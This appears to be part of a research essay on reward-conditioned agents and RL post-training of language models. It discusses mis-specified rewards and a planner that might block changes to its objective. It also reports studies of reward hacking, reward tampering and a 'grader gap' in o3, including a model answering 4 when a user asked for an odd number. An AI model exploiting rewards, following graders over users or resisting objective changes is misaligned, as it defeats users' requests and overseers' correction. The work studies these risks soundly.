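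### Objectives that the preparation favours

The argument for separation assumes that the first stage leaves the objective open. In practice, the designer has already made several choices that favour some objectives:

| Choice before the reward arrives | Objectives at a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Data | Those whose best policies have a high concentrability coefficient |
| Features | Those that depend on quantities the features leave out |
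| Practice rewards | Those unlike the tasks the agent practised |
| Imitation penalty, as in Meta Motivo | Those that call for movement unlike the recordings |

Learning the reward from people doesn't remove these biases. If someone prefers gentle movement and no feature measures force, their answers will look inconsistent given the available features, or the fitting procedure will attribute them to another feature that happens to correlate with force.

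The biases matter most when the designer tries to correct a mistake. Suppose an agent has stored only A, B and C, and the designer first rewards x. The agent plays A. The designer then realises that y would have been just as good and that the real concern is z, and changes the reward to "avoid z". A and B now tie for the best stored action, so the agent may keep playing A even though the designer changed the objective correctly and the agent processed the change correctly. Only more training, or a planner that knows about D, would make the correction effective.

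A designer could pretrain the agent for a wider range of rewards, which can provably work in finite environments with enough data. A network of limited size will inevitably do better on some objectives than others, but the designer can choose those objectives deliberately and document them, so that whoever supplies the reward later knows what to expect.

### Competence at the wrong objective

If pretraining succeeds completely, the agent has low regret for every reward, including rewards that nobody should have given. If the designer means to penalise z but gets the sign wrong, an agent with all four actions plays C and ends in z 90% of the time. An agent that had stored only A and B would have ended there 5% of the time whatever the sign, so its narrow training would have protected the designer from the mistake.

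As with the list of rounded rewards, small errors in the reward values can cause only a small loss. The loss has no such limit when the reward omits a term or measures the wrong thing. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models in four games with deliberate loopholes, including a flawed proxy for the real goal and a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

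The natural defence is to make the objective easy to correct, but this works only if the damage is reversible and the agent lets the designer intervene. An FB agent has no incentive to prevent a change of $z$, because $F(s,a,z)$ predicts what happens if the agent follows $\pi_z$ forever, so the possibility of a new $z$ doesn't lower any predicted return. But a more complete model of the environment can make the objective harder to replace. A planner whose world model includes the designer and the effect of new instructions can predict that a new objective would reduce its return on the current one, and blocking the change might then be its best plan.

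Separation also gives a great deal of control to whoever supplies the reward. An agent in a state with high POWER can achieve many goals, and if it has no objective of its own, it achieves those of whoever sends it $z$, whether that is the owner, a customer or a thief. Training doesn't determine who should be able to send it.

With preference learning, the people who answer the questions share this control, and they may disagree. Suppose half of them want only x and half want only y. A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to all their answers values x and y equally and z less, so the agent plays D. Each group then gets its preferred outcome 49% of the time, whereas A or B would give one group its preferred outcome 90% of the time and the other 5%. That may be a fair compromise, but the designer made it by pooling the answers, perhaps without noticing.

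### How far language models fit the picture

Developers train language models in two stages that resemble this division. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

What the first stage makes likely limits what the second can achieve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this for Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers and a reward function picks the best. Let $\pi$ be a source of good answers and $\hat\pi$ the pretrained model. They define

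$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where $x$ is a random prompt and $y$ an answer to it. This is the share of good answers that the model gives at most $1/N$ as often as the source does, so a low value is better. The ratio plays the same part as concentrability does for a dataset. If the model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of writing a correct answer, 100 attempts succeed about 1% of the time and 10,000 attempts about 63%.

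Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which change the model's weights, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also find that cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, can keep improving while coverage gets worse, because cross-entropy is an average and coverage depends on rare answers. They assume that the pretraining data give good answers a reasonable probability. The answers don't have to appear in the data word for word, since a model can combine familiar steps in a new way.

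Unlike giving an FB agent its reward, the second stage changes the network. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this stage can also change traits the reward doesn't target, and describe the effect with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones sound confident. If training raises the share of correct answers to 75% and leaves those two rates unchanged, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 55%, although nobody rewarded confidence. The equation's estimates closely tracked the changes in models trained with GRPO.

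Training might give a model a general tendency to work out what earns reward and do it, which would make the model resemble a reward-conditioned agent. This tendency is hard to detect because the model behaves like one whose goal is to do the task properly, as long as the grader (the program or model that scores the answers) rewards only proper solutions.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate what a model can do from what it is told to do by changing what it believes. They train one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one coding style and users or developers want another. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then compare how often the two copies use a given style. The difference, which they call the grader gap, measures how far the model follows the grader's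 preference over that of users or developers.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. In two honesty tests, the late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that others had trained to exploit flawed rewards. Its gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

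The varied tasks of modern training may encourage models to reason about reward. *Physics of RL* argues this with a toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with skills specific to each task. If such reasoning helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, it comes to dominate as the variety of tasks grows, even if it was very rare at the start. A model trained on a few tasks can memorise what works in each, much as an agent with few possible rewards can store a policy for each one. The toy model's other assumptions are crude. For example, it assumes that improving at a task through its specific skills doesn't help the model when it reasons about reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training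 setups.

Language models and reward-conditioned agents both change their behaviour when the reward, or their belief about it, changes, so both can pursue a bad reward competently. But an FB agent receives its reward as an explicit input, and the designer knows which reward it is following. A language model has to infer what the grader rewards, and that can conflict with what the user has asked for. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

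A larger grader gap also doesn't imply low regret on arbitrary rewards. The o3 tests covered a few coding styles and two honesty scenarios, and the model may respond to the grader's wishes without being able to satisfy them. Training could also produce motives other than seeking reward, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several nearby ones are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A model might also have learned a fixed habit that happened to score well, such as skipping difficult tests in its code. New documents about the grader's preferences wouldn't necessarily change that habit, so a developer couldn't count on redirecting the model by changing what it believes is rewarded.
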